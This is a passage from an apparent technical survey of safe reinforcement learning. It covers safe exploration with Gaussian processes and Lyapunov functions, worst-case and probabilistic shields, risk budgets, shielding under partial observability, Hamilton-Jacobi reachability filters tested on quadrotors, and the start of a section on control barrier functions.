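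Later work has relaxed some of SafeMDP's restrictions. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the arrival and return tests to actions with uncertain results. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the GP with a weighted average of nearby readings. A GP's computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. On a Martian grid of 40 by 40 cells, exploration with the new method took 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for a GP-based successor of SafeMDP. The new method committed no violations, while the GP-based method committed one, but the new method expands the safe set more cautiously and needs more measurements.

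### Lyapunov functions and learned dynamics

SafeMDP needs a finite list of states and full knowledge of where each action leads. A swinging pendulum has infinitely many states, and the designer may know its mass and friction only roughly. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) therefore lets the agent learn the dynamics, and defines safety as the ability to return to a resting point.

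The method uses a Lyapunov function $v(x)$, which is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, the energy is often a good choice. If a policy lowers $v$ at every step from every state in the set $\mathcal V(c) = \{x : v(x) \le c\}$, the system can never leave this set and eventually settles at the resting point. The set $\mathcal V(c)$ plays the same role as SafeMDP's certified cells, and the policy itself provides the route back to the resting point.

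The agent starts with an approximate physical model and uses a GP to learn its errors. For each state and action, this gives an upper bound $u_n(x,a)$ on the value of $v$ after the next step. The algorithm checks a grid of states with spacing $\tau$ and looks for the largest $c$ such that

$$u_n(x,\pi(x)) < v(x) - L_{\Delta v}\,\tau \quad \text{for every grid point in } \mathcal V(c).$$

The last term covers the states between the grid points. A simple example ignores this term and uses $v(x) = x^2$. At $x = 1$ the model predicts a next state of 0.9, with an error of at most 0.15. In the worst case $v$ rises from 1 to $1.05^2 \approx 1.10$, so the state fails the test. If more data reduce the error bound to 0.05, the worst case is $0.95^2 \approx 0.90$, and the state passes.

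While exploring, the agent may try any action whose worst-case result still lies inside $\mathcal V(c)$, even if it temporarily raises $v$. It chooses the state and action with the most uncertain outcome, and its current policy then brings it back. Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, starting from a policy based on a model with too little mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region was larger, control had improved, and the pendulum had never fallen. As with SafeMDP, the theoretical intervals were too wide to be practical, so the experiment fixed the multiplier at 2, which gives a high-probability guarantee for each state but not for all states together. The computation needed for the grid check also grows quickly with the number of state variables.

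### Recovery-based shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* avoids the grid by checking only the agent's next action. The designer supplies a linear backup controller and an invariant set, a region that the system never leaves under this controller. The agent may leave this set as long as the backup controller can bring it back.

Before each action, a GP model of the dynamics predicts the states that would follow if the agent took the proposed action once and the backup controller then ran for $N$ steps. Each prediction is an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. If all the ellipsoids satisfy the safety constraints and the last one lies inside the invariant set, the agent takes its action. Otherwise, the backup controller acts. The previous check already established that the backup controller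 can recover from the current state, so the same argument applies at every step. If the tolerated failure probability is $10^{-4}$ per step, a 1,000-step episode is guaranteed to stay safe with probability at least 0.90.

The learned policy trains on short simulated runs inside the GP model, where crashes do no harm. The experiments covered ten tasks: two versions of balancing a pole on a cart, a car climbing out of a valley, four obstacle courses, two roads with a speed limit, and Hopper, a one-legged robot. The baselines included CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which limit expected cost, and model predictive shielding (MPS), which does a similar check for a recovery but uses exact dynamics. The table gives the return and safety probability at the end of training for six of the tasks, averaged over five runs.

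| Task | GP shield | MPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, balancing | 200 / 1.000 | 200 / 1.000 | 200 / 1.000 | 188 / 0.910 |
| Cartpole, moving | 30.7 / 1.000 | 43.2 / 1.000 | 152 / 0.980 | 171 / 0.811 |
| Mountain car | 91.3 / 1.000 | 85.1 / 1.000 | −30.4 / 0.995 | 73.2 / 0.884 |
| Second obstacle course | 22.9 / 1.000 | −1.8 / 1.000 | 15.3 / 0.939 | 34.2 / 0.000 |
| Road | 23.0 / 1.000 | 22.7 / 1.000 | 22.9 / 0.974 | 22.9 / 0.000 |
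| Hopper | 1000 / 1.000 | 1000 / 1.000 | 1005 / 0.976 | 624 / 0.000 |

The GP shield and MPS reached a safety probability of 1.000 on all ten tasks, while CPO reached it on two and PPO-Lagrangian on one. The comparison is uneven, because CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had no backup controller or invariant set, while MPS knew the dynamics and ran without noise or disturbances. Safety came with lower reward on the moving version of cartpole, where CPO's reward was about five times the GP shield's.

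The perfect score on Hopper came from the backup controller, which kept the robot upright. The invariant set was too small for hopping, so the shield intervened at every step and the learned policy never acted. The return of 1,000 is the reward for 1,000 steps without a fall.

The figures also describe only the end of training. Violations occurred early on, while the GP model was poorly calibrated (its error bars did not yet cover the true dynamics). The algorithm also fills its data buffer with random experience before the shield starts to operate. The guarantee applies only once the model is calibrated, so it does not cover early training, when the agent has the least information about the system. An engineer could collect the first data under the backup controller inside the invariant set, but those data would be of little use for predicting how the system behaves elsewhere.

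### When the premises fail

All these methods need a safe set to start from. This is easy for a rover, since Turchetta and colleagues note that a single state is enough if the rover can stay there. A newly built fixed-wing drone has no such state in the air because it cannot stop, so it has no safe set to expand until somebody designs a controller that keeps it flying. The starting set also limits what the agent can ever reach. If unsafe ground separates two safe plateaus, a rover that starts on one will never explore the other.

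Safety must also vary smoothly. In the corridor example, the rover concluded that C was safe because B had a lower bound of 0.5. If a stairwell begins between B and C, the safety feature drops by far more than 0.3 in a metre, and the rover drives over the edge despite having certified C as safe. A larger Lipschitz constant would have prevented this, but it slows exploration everywhere. With $L = 0.6$, the rover could not enter B until more measurements had raised the lower bound at A from 0.5 to 0.6.

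The agent cannot safely learn the right constant by trial and error either. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) observes that estimating it requires measurements, which must themselves be safe. The constant has to come from physics or a good simulator. Murali and colleagues used the same constant on Mars as on a randomly generated test grid, so the lack of safety violations on Mars is encouraging but does not follow from their theorem.

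The confidence bounds are probably the weakest premise, because they can be wrong even on smooth terrain. Suppose the rover measures exactly 0.9 at A and relies on the GP alone to judge C, two metres away. With a standard bell-shaped kernel, a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1, the lower bound at C depends on the length scale, the distance over which values stay similar. A length scale of 10 metres gives a lower bound of 0.49, which counts as safe, while 1 metre gives −1.86, which does not. If the designer chooses 10 metres when 1 metre is correct, the rover may enter an unsafe cell that the GP rates as safe with high confidence.

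Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, examined this problem in SafeOpt, the controller-tuning algorithm on which SafeMDP builds. Every earlier implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb, usually two standard deviations, instead of the theoretical interval, and so lost the guarantee. The theoretical interval requires a limit on the roughness of the unknown function, like $B$ above, and they found no way to derive one from ordinary engineering knowledge. In their simulations, an invalid limit led to significant safety violations. Their alternative bases safety only on a known Lipschitz constant and a known limit on the noise. Engineers can at least interpret these two numbers, but the method would still fail in the stairwell example.

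Wrong settings do not always cause harm. In one test in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), the algorithm stayed safe with the wrong kernel, though without any guarantee. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that many studies fix the GP's settings in advance, and that it is often unclear how to choose them for a truly unknown function.

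Recovery-based shielding also assumes that the predicted states follow a bell-shaped distribution. On the first obstacle course, 13 of 21 predictions failed a statistical test of this assumption. The deviations were mostly small, and the approximate sampling behind the test may explain some of them. But a shield that allows one failure in ten thousand steps depends on the far tails of the distribution, where a small error in shape can matter greatly.

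## Shields computed from a model of the environment

The methods in the previous section use noisy measurements to estimate where danger begins. If the designer can write down everything the environment might do, a computer can work out before training which actions could lead to failure. A *shield* blocks or replaces those actions while the agent is running. It is one kind of safety filter, which is any component that checks a proposed action and may change it.

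*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea from earlier work on reactive systems, which respond continually to inputs, and set two requirements. *Safety* means that the agent and shield together never violate the specification, whatever the agent proposes. *Minimum interference* means that the shield forbids only actions that could endanger safety. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone, since a shield that always orders a robot to stand still may well be safe and one that does nothing never interferes.

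### Before or after the agent

In *pre-shielding*, the shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions at each step, and the agent picks one. In *post-shielding*, the agent proposes an action, and the shield passes it on to the environment if it is safe and replaces it if it is not.

Pre-shielding leaves the final choice with the agent, but the learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) write in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that versions of PPO and deep Q-learning can do this. Post-shielding works with any agent, including one already trained, but it needs a rule for choosing the replacement action. The shield can call a fixed fallback policy, draw a safe action at random, or pick the safe action closest to the agent's proposal. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes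 the first safe one. The choice of replacement also affects what the agent learns, because the reward depends on the action the shield executes.

Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) point out in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that waiting until the last safe moment to interfere can make a robot oscillate at the edge of the safe set or leave it stuck there with its task unfinished. Their shield checks several steps ahead, so it interferes earlier than safety strictly requires. If it finds a problem, it simulates what would happen with the shield active and uses the results to choose a replacement action that still earns a good reward.

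### From a specification to a game

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the construction with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second. Whether it is open or closed, 0 to 1 litre flows out per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent's task is to save heating energy, but it is not given the relationship between energy use and water level.

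The designer writes the safety rules in linear temporal logic, where $G$ means "at every step" and $X$ means "at the next step". The rule for closing the valve is

$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big).$$

If the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must also be closed in the two seconds after that. A similar rule applies to opening the valve, and two more rules cover the water level. A program then turns these four rules into a shield.

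1. **Translate the rules into an automaton.** This is a machine with finitely many states that reads the water level and valve setting every second. Its state records how long the valve has kept its current setting, and any violation sends it to an error state. The translation works for every *safety property*, a rule whose violations all show up after finitely many steps. "The drone eventually arrives" is not a safety property, because no finite delay proves that the drone will never arrive.
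2. **Describe the environment with a second automaton.** This *abstraction* must include everything the real tank can do, but it may include more. With the valve open, the level changes by 0 to +2 litres per second, and with the valve closed by −1 to 0. The abstraction omits the heater, which has no bearing on these rules.
3. **Combine the two.** Each state of the combined system pairs a valve history with a water level. The tank needs 602 states.
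4. **Treat the result as a game.** One player sets the valve. The other chooses any change in level that the abstraction permits, and wins if the valve player breaks a rule. This guards against every permitted sequence of events, however unlikely.

The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which can raise the level by 6 litres, from 93 to 99. A rule that checked only the next second would let the agent open the valve at 97 litres, and the tank could overflow before the agent was allowed to close it.

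If a pipe bursts and the tank loses 5 litres per second, the level falls faster than the abstraction allows. The construction then counts the game as a win for the player controlling the valve, and the shield no longer guarantees anything.

### Finding the dangerous states

The game is solved by working backwards from failure. Let $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ be the set of states that the environment can produce after action $a$ in state $s$. The computation starts with the failure states, $D_0 = F$, and repeats

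$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\, s : \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \cap D_k \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for every action } a \,\}.$$

Each round adds the states in which every action could lead into the set found so far. When a round adds nothing, the computation has reached a *fixed point*. The states outside the final set form the safe set $W$, which game theorists call the winning region. The shield allows action $a$ in state $s$ if $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ lies inside $W$. Computing time grows only linearly with the size of the game graph.

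Könighofer and colleagues use the example of a delivery drone in the wind, which can be simplified to a grid of 16 cells. Suppose the drone can fly only north or east, and a gust can turn either move into a north-east one. Column 4 has buildings in rows A to C, and row D is a landing strip, where the flight ends.

- **Round 1.** From 3B, flying north leads to 3C or, with a gust, into the building at 4C. Flying east hits a building either way. So 3B is dangerous, and so is 3A for the same reasons. Cell 3C is not, because flying north from there always reaches the landing strip.
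- **Round 2.** From 2A, flying north leads to 2B or 3B, and flying east leads to 3A or 3B. Both actions can now end in a dangerous cell, so 2A joins the set.
- **Round 3.** From 1A, flying east could lead to 2A, but flying north leads to 1B or 2B, which are both safe. No cell joins the set, and the computation stops.

The table gives the finished shield, with the allowed actions for each safe cell.

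| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | landing strip | landing strip | landing strip | landing strip |
| **C** | north, east | north, east | north | building |
| **B** | north, east | north | dangerous | building |
| **A** | north | dangerous | dangerous | building |

### Results of the first shields

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their construction meets both requirements. For minimum interference, they showed that for every blocked action there is a possible environment, consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, in which the action creates some chance of a violation that no later behaviour can remove. They also showed that learning algorithms keep their convergence guarantees, because a fixed shield and a Markov decision process together form another Markov decision process, provided the agent can observe the shield's state where it matters.

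They tested shields in four kinds of task:

| Task | Safety rule | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Two grid worlds | No crashes; in one grid, at most two consecutive steps on a bomb | No violations, and usually faster learning |
| Simulated car | Do not hit a wall | No crashes; without a shield, the car still crashed at the end of training |
| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not too early without divers | No violations, and about the same score |
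| Water tank | The rules above | Optimal policy reached much sooner |

Computing a shield took two seconds or less in the tasks with a reported time. In the larger grid, only one agent found the best path: a shielded agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty when the shield corrected it.

The grid-world shields used an exact model of the environment. In *Seaquest*, the agent received only the screen image, while the shield read depth, oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need sensors for all three, and the proof does not cover sensor errors.

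### Probabilistic shields

A worst-case shield ignores how likely an event is, so it must guard against even a one-in-a-million gust of wind. If rare events can cause failure from any state, every state is dangerous and no shield exists. A *probabilistic shield* uses the transition probabilities to allow actions whose risk is small enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) introduced the approach and tested it on the arcade game PAC-MAN and a simulated warehouse, with shields that assessed risk over the next ten steps.

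Let $x_h(s)$ be the smallest probability of failure within $h$ steps that any policy can achieve from state $s$. It is 1 in a failure state. Elsewhere $x_0(s) = 0$, and

$$x_h(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{h-1}(s').$$

The computer fills in the values for $h = 1$, then $h = 2$, and so on, a technique known as dynamic programming. The risk of a particular action is the same sum without the minimum, and the shield allows the action if

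$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{h-1}(s') \le \varepsilon.$$

Suppose gusts on the drone's grid have a probability of 0.1, and the horizon is long enough to finish any flight. The best action from 3B is north, with a risk of 0.1. The best action from 3A is also north, with a risk of $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. Flying north from 2A fails only if gusts strike twice in a row, so the risk is 0.01. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the drone may now enter 2A, which the worst-case shield had blocked. It still may not fly east from 2B, where the risk is 0.09.

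The calculated risk also depends on the horizon $h$. With $h = 1$, flying east from 2B has a risk of zero, because the drone cannot hit a building until the second step. In tasks that never end, if there is some small risk at every step, a very long horizon makes failure almost certain and the shield nearly as strict as a worst-case one. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure takes.

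Because a probabilistic shield permits some risk, the agent can by chance reach a state where every action's risk exceeds the threshold, such as 3A on the grid. The shield then needs a fallback policy, such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action available.

### Two drone demonstrations

Könighofer and colleagues tested both types of shield on simulated delivery drones. In the first demonstration, a drone had to deliver a package without hitting buildings or a second drone, which the shield assumed was trying to cause a collision. Over five training runs of about 120,000 steps each, the shielded agent never violated the safety rule. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but it took several times as long and collided repeatedly during training. The hard part of the task was avoiding the other drone, which the shield handled from the start.

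The second demonstration had no other drone, but at each step wind had a 5 per cent chance of displacing the learning drone. The shields looked 20 steps ahead, with thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations. Agents with a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with a threshold of 0.

With a risk threshold of 0, the shield stopped the drone from flying through the gap between two buildings, because a gust there might cause a crash, so the drone had to take a long way round. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest route, close to the walls, where it risked a penalty for crashing. With a small permitted risk, the shield removed the worst options from the search but left most of the useful ones, so the drone could use the gap but had to keep slightly further from the walls.

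### When permitted risks add up

With a threshold of 0.05 in this demonstration, more than 5 per cent of flights can still crash. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which an episode has four steps, each offering two actions. Action A is safe, while action B causes failure with probability 0.1 and otherwise moves the agent to the next step. The designer wants the failure probability of the whole episode to be at most 0.1.

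At the first step, the shield finds that B has a risk of 0.1 if the agent chooses A from then on, so it allows B. If the agent survives, the same calculation at the second step gives the same answer. An agent that takes B every time fails with probability

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34,$$

more than three times the limit, although the shield approved each action. With 20 steps the figure would be 0.88. The designer can choose between three rules:

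| Rule | Highest possible failure probability | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each step afresh | 0.34 | The episode can exceed its limit |
| Allow B only if the agent has not taken it before | 0.1 | The shield has to track past risks and is harder to compute |
| Never allow B | 0 | In other problems, this can block every action even though safe policies exist |

Könighofer and colleagues chose to judge each step without counting earlier risk, arguing that a shield with a memory restricts the agent because of risks it has already survived. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which learns the shield's model from data, also ignores past risk, to keep the computation tractable. But a designer who asked for at most one failure in ten episodes will probably not accept a shield that ignores past risk if it allows one in three.

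*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) proves that no shield can always keep the total risk within a limit between 0 and 1 and also leave every safe policy alone. The proof uses a small example in which chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability, and on each side the agent can choose a safe action or one that is certain to fail. With a limit of 0.5, a policy that fails on only one side is safe, but a policy that fails on both is not. When the agent arrives on the left and proposes the failing action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done on the right. Allowing the failing action on both sides lets the total risk reach 1, while blocking it on either side interferes with a safe policy.

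Heck and colleagues build shields that are always safe and become more permissive over time. They start with a shield that allows no avoidable risk and record which actions the agent wanted to take. They then add permissions one by one, keeping each only if the worst policy the shield now allows stays within the risk limit. They must wait until an episode ends to update the shield, because changing it mid-episode can let unsafe policies through.

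In one test, a reward-seeking agent flew a simulated delivery drone with a failure limit of 0.2.

| Shield | Failure probability | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% |
| Worst-case | 0 | 20.7% |
| Step-by-step probabilistic | 0.240 | 100% |
| Built up during operation | 0.160 | 53.8% |
| Built in advance from recorded behaviour | 0.200 | 65.6% |

The step-by-step shield had no effect here, but in other cases it was the better choice. For example, an agent trained to be cautious had a failure probability of only 0.014 on the same task. The step-by-step shield did not interfere with it, while the shield built from recorded behaviour still blocked about 15 per cent of its actions.

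### Giving the agent a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the remaining risk part of the state. The agent starts with a budget $q$ equal to the failure limit. With each action, it also decides how much budget $q(s')$ it will have in each possible next state. For a single action, the choice has to satisfy

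$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q(s') \le q \qquad \text{and} \qquad q(s') \ge \beta(s'),$$

where $\beta(s')$ is an upper estimate of the smallest failure probability achievable from $s'$. In a failure state, $\beta$ is 1.

In the four-step episode, the agent starts with $q = 0.1$. Taking B requires $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9\,q' \le 0.1$, so the remaining budget $q'$ is zero and the agent has to choose A from then on. If B had a risk of 0.05, the budget after surviving it would be $0.05/0.95 \approx 0.053$, enough to take B once more. The total risk would be $1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$, which is within the limit.

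Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy in this enlarged problem respects the limit, both during and after training. The best of these policies earns almost as much reward as the best safe policy in the original problem, and the gap depends on the accuracy of $\beta$. This is consistent with the result of Heck and colleagues, because the agent has to commit in advance. In the left-or-right example, it must divide its budget between the two sides before chance decides between them. The enlarged problem is harder to learn, since the state now includes a continuous number and the agent also has to learn how to divide its budget.

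These details affect how much the delivery robot with two routes can earn. A step-by-step shield with a threshold of 0.1 always blocks the short route, whose failure probability is 0.2. The robot takes the long route, earns 6 and never fails, even while learning. A risk budget of 0.1 lets the robot choose between the routes by tossing a fair coin and earn 8 on average, as in the constrained Markov decision process.

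The step-by-step result depends on how the designer divides the short route into steps. Suppose the model splits it into three stretches, each with a failure probability of 0.072, and lets the robot switch to a safe path after each one. Each stretch is below the threshold of 0.1, so the robot may drive all three, even though the total risk is the same 0.2 that the shield blocked before.

### Explaining a shield

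A finished shield is often a table with thousands of entries, from which an operator can't see why it stopped the drone from turning. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) explains a shield's decisions at three levels. A decision tree first sorts states into four classes: safe (every action is within the threshold), critical (only some are), dangerous (none is) and unsafe (the agent has already failed). With a threshold of 0 and an unlimited horizon, "dangerous" means the same as in the worst-case game. A second tree shows which actions the shield allows in states like the current one. If the operator asks about a blocked action, the program lists the most likely ways that action could lead to failure, stopping once their combined probability passes the threshold.

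For a simulated three-lane motorway, the shield had 232,216 table entries. A single decision tree needed 555 nodes, while the two-level version had 57 in the first tree and an average of about 45 in the second. The reduction was much smaller in a simpler version with fixed speeds, where a single tree needed only 18 nodes. The trees also rely partly on measurements that a person must suggest, such as the distance to the next vehicle. Rieder and colleagues have not yet tested whether people find the explanations helpful.

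### When the agent cannot see its exact state

All the shields so far require the agent's exact state. In fog, the drone might know only that it is in 1B or 2B. Flying north is safe from both, but flying east is safe only from 1B, so a shield should allow only north. Sometimes no single action is safe in every state the agent might be in, even though the agent could stay safe from any of them if it knew which one it was in.

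Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, build a shield for agents that can't observe the full state. The shield tracks the *belief support*, the set of states that fit everything the agent has observed and done, and allows an action only if every belief support that could follow is also safe. The designer has to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. If the only goal is to avoid failure, the model may include transitions that never happen, as long as it also includes all the transitions that do.

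The experiments compared agents on six simulated tasks, such as refuelling on the way to a goal and avoiding moving robots. The table gives the average number of episodes out of 5,000 with a violation for REINFORCE, a standard algorithm.

| Use of the shield | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
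| Faded out gradually after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

An agent that has always had a shield has had no reason to learn which actions to avoid, which explains the many violations after the shield was suddenly removed. Removing it gradually gave the agent a chance to learn this, though with a few failures along the way. Shielded agents also tended to learn faster, because crashes no longer cut their episodes short and they reached the goal more often. But a shield does not steer the agent towards its goal. In one task with a moving robot to avoid, an agent acting at random reached the goal in about 1 per cent of attempts without a shield and still only 8 per cent with one.

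Belief supports also make the computation much larger, because each one is a subset of the states. Twenty states have more than a million subsets, and each additional state doubles the number. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) searches for a large safe region instead of the largest one and can handle problems with billions of belief supports. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses smaller sub-shields to limit the size of the belief supports.

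## Reachable sets, barrier functions and predictive filters

A shield stored as a table needs a finite list of states, such as the 602 states of the water tank. A car's position and speed vary continuously, so no table can list them all. Control engineers have three standard ways to keep such a system safe. They can compute the largest safe set from the equations of motion, describe a safe set by a formula and limit how fast the system approaches the set's edge, or check at every step that an escape plan still exists.

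### A braking car

A car with speed $v$ and braking deceleration $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ to stop. At 10 m/s, with brakes that deliver 5 m/s², this is 10 metres. If the car is driving towards a wall at distance $x$, its safe set contains every pair $(x,v)$ with

$$x \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

Rain or worn tyres might reduce the braking to 4 m/s², and the car would then need 12.5 metres to stop. A designer who wants a hard guarantee has to plan for this weaker braking, so the worst-case rule forbids a car at 10 m/s from being 11 metres from the wall, although on most days it would stop with a metre to spare. If the designer also allows for ice and a deceleration of 2 m/s², the required distance doubles to 25 metres.

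### The reachability value

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability extends this calculation to systems with no simple formula for the stopping distance. It starts from a margin function $\ell(s)$, which is positive in acceptable states and negative in failure states. For the car, the margin is the distance to the wall, and it turns negative if the car would have gone past it. The *reachability value* is the smallest margin the system will ever have if the controller acts as safely as possible and the disturbance does as much harm as possible:

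$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{w}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t).$$

The disturbance $w$ represents everything the controller does not choose, such as wind or weak brakes, within bounds set by the designer. For the car with brakes between 4 and 5 m/s², the value is $V(x,v) = x - v^2/8$. At 10 m/s, it is 0.5 metres if the wall is 13 metres away and −1.5 metres if the wall is 11 metres away. If the value is negative, the controller cannot guarantee that it will avoid failure. The states with $V(s) \ge 0$ form the largest possible safe set.

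In discrete time and without disturbances, the value satisfies a Bellman equation, which Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, write as

$$V(s) = \min\big\{\,\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V(s')\,\big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The maximum picks the action with the safest future. The outer minimum compares that future with the present, because a good future cannot undo a small margin now. Unlike the Bellman equation for reward, this one adds nothing up. A trajectory is only as safe as its worst moment.

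Suppose a vehicle is on a row of five cells, A to E, where E is over the edge of a cliff. On A and B it can stay or drive one cell forward, and from B it can also reverse to A. Cells C and D are icy, so there it slides one cell forward whatever it does. The computation starts with $V = \ell$ and applies the Bellman equation to every cell in each round.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
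| Margin $\ell$ | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| $V$ after round 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| $V$ after round 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A third round leaves all the values unchanged. C and D are dangerous states because their margins are positive but their values are negative. At B, the best next value is 4, from reversing to A, but the value stays at 3 because the vehicle's present margin is 3.

A disturbance adds a second player to the equation:

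$$V(s) = \min\big\{\,\ell(s),\ \max_{a}\min_{w} V(s')\,\big\}.$$

If wind can push the vehicle one cell further forward than intended, the value of A drops to 3, since the vehicle might end up on B. Both cells remain safe, but the vehicle now has to reverse from B because the wind could push it onto the ice if it stayed there.

In continuous time, the same condition becomes a differential equation. Once $V$ has stopped changing with the time horizon,

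$$\min\big\{\,\ell(s) - V(s),\ \max_{a}\min_{w} \nabla V(s)\cdot f(s,a,w)\,\big\} = 0,$$

where $f$ gives the rate of change of the state. The second term is the rate at which the value changes when both sides play their best. For the car under full braking it equals $-v + (v/4)\,b$. With $b = 4$ this is zero, so the car keeps exactly the margin it was promised. With $b = 5$ and a speed of 10 m/s, the margin grows by 2.5 metres per second. Few systems have a formula for $V$, and the usual method computes it on a grid, which engineers have done in practice for at most about six state variables, according to Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*.

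### Learning inside the safe set

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) uses the value function to build a simple safety filter. The learning algorithm can choose any action while $V(s) > 0$. When the system reaches the edge of the safe set, the filter switches to the action that raises $V$ fastest under the worst-case disturbance. Like a post-shield, the filter works with any learning algorithm.

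The guarantee depends on the disturbance bounds. Wide bounds shrink the safe set and leave little room to learn, while bounds that are too narrow may miss what the real system does. Fisac and colleagues therefore let the system estimate the bounds from its own experience:

1. Measure the acceleration and subtract what the model predicted. The difference is the disturbance at that state.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to these differences. At each state, take the interval that should contain the disturbance with probability 0.95 as the new bound.
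3. Recompute $V$ and the safe set with the new bounds.
4. Until the next recomputation, keep updating the probability $\lambda(s)$ that the disturbance at the current state lies within its bound. If $\lambda(s)$ falls to a chosen threshold, switch to the safe action even though $V(s)$ is still positive.

The fourth step is needed because recomputing the safe set can take minutes, and the system may encounter new conditions in the meantime. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean. If new measurements shift the estimated disturbance by one standard deviation, $\lambda$ falls from 0.95 to 0.83. If they shift it by two, $\lambda$ falls to 0.48.

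Fisac and colleagues proved that the system stays safe if the bounds hold along a single contour of $V$ between the system and the edge of the safe set, even if they are wrong elsewhere. If the car's model is correct wherever a worst-case stop would leave 3 metres to spare, the car can always keep those 3 metres, even if the model is wrong closer to the wall. A filter that tracked the probability of finding such a contour would give a guarantee for the whole future. However, the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once, so the experiments used $\lambda(s)$, which covers only the current state.

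They tested the framework on small quadrotor drones that learned to follow a changing target height without hitting the floor or the ceiling. In the first test, the learning algorithm started with all its parameters at zero, so the drone began by falling. The filter applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. For a while the drone hovered unsteadily at the edge of the safe set, and the constant interventions slowed learning because the algorithm could learn little from them about how the drone flew under its own policy. After about a minute the drone was roughly following the target, and it never crashed.

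In the second test, the drone computed a new safe set after ten seconds of flight, using very little data, and the set was too large. The online check detected that the measured disturbances were close to their bounds and kept the drone away from the floor until more data produced a better estimate.

In the third test, the researchers switched on a fan near the floor. The drone hit the ground several times without the check, but with it the drone retreated and stayed out of the disturbed air. The fan's effect grew gradually as the drone descended, which probably helped, because a sudden gust at the edge of the safe set would have left the check no time to react.

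The switching rule also assumes that the filter can act the moment $V$ reaches zero, but a digital controller acts only at intervals. Suppose it updates every 0.1 seconds and the car is driving at 10 m/s, 13 metres from the wall. $V$ is 0.5, so the filter does nothing. At the next update, the car is 12 metres away and $V$ is −0.5. Engineers often add a hand-picked margin to prevent this. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) computes the smallest sufficient margin by finding every state from which the worst possible action could reach the dangerous set before the next update. For a car that holds its speed, this adds one metre. In one simulated run with updates every 0.2 seconds, a robot clipped an obstacle with the ordinary filter but went round it with the expanded set.

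### Control barrier functions

A switching filter ignores the edge of the safe set until the system gets there. A *control barrier function* limits the speed of approach instead. It is a function $h(s)$ that is at least zero exactly on a chosen safe set, and for which every state in that set has an action that satisfies

$$\dot h(s,a) \ge -\alpha\,h(s).$$

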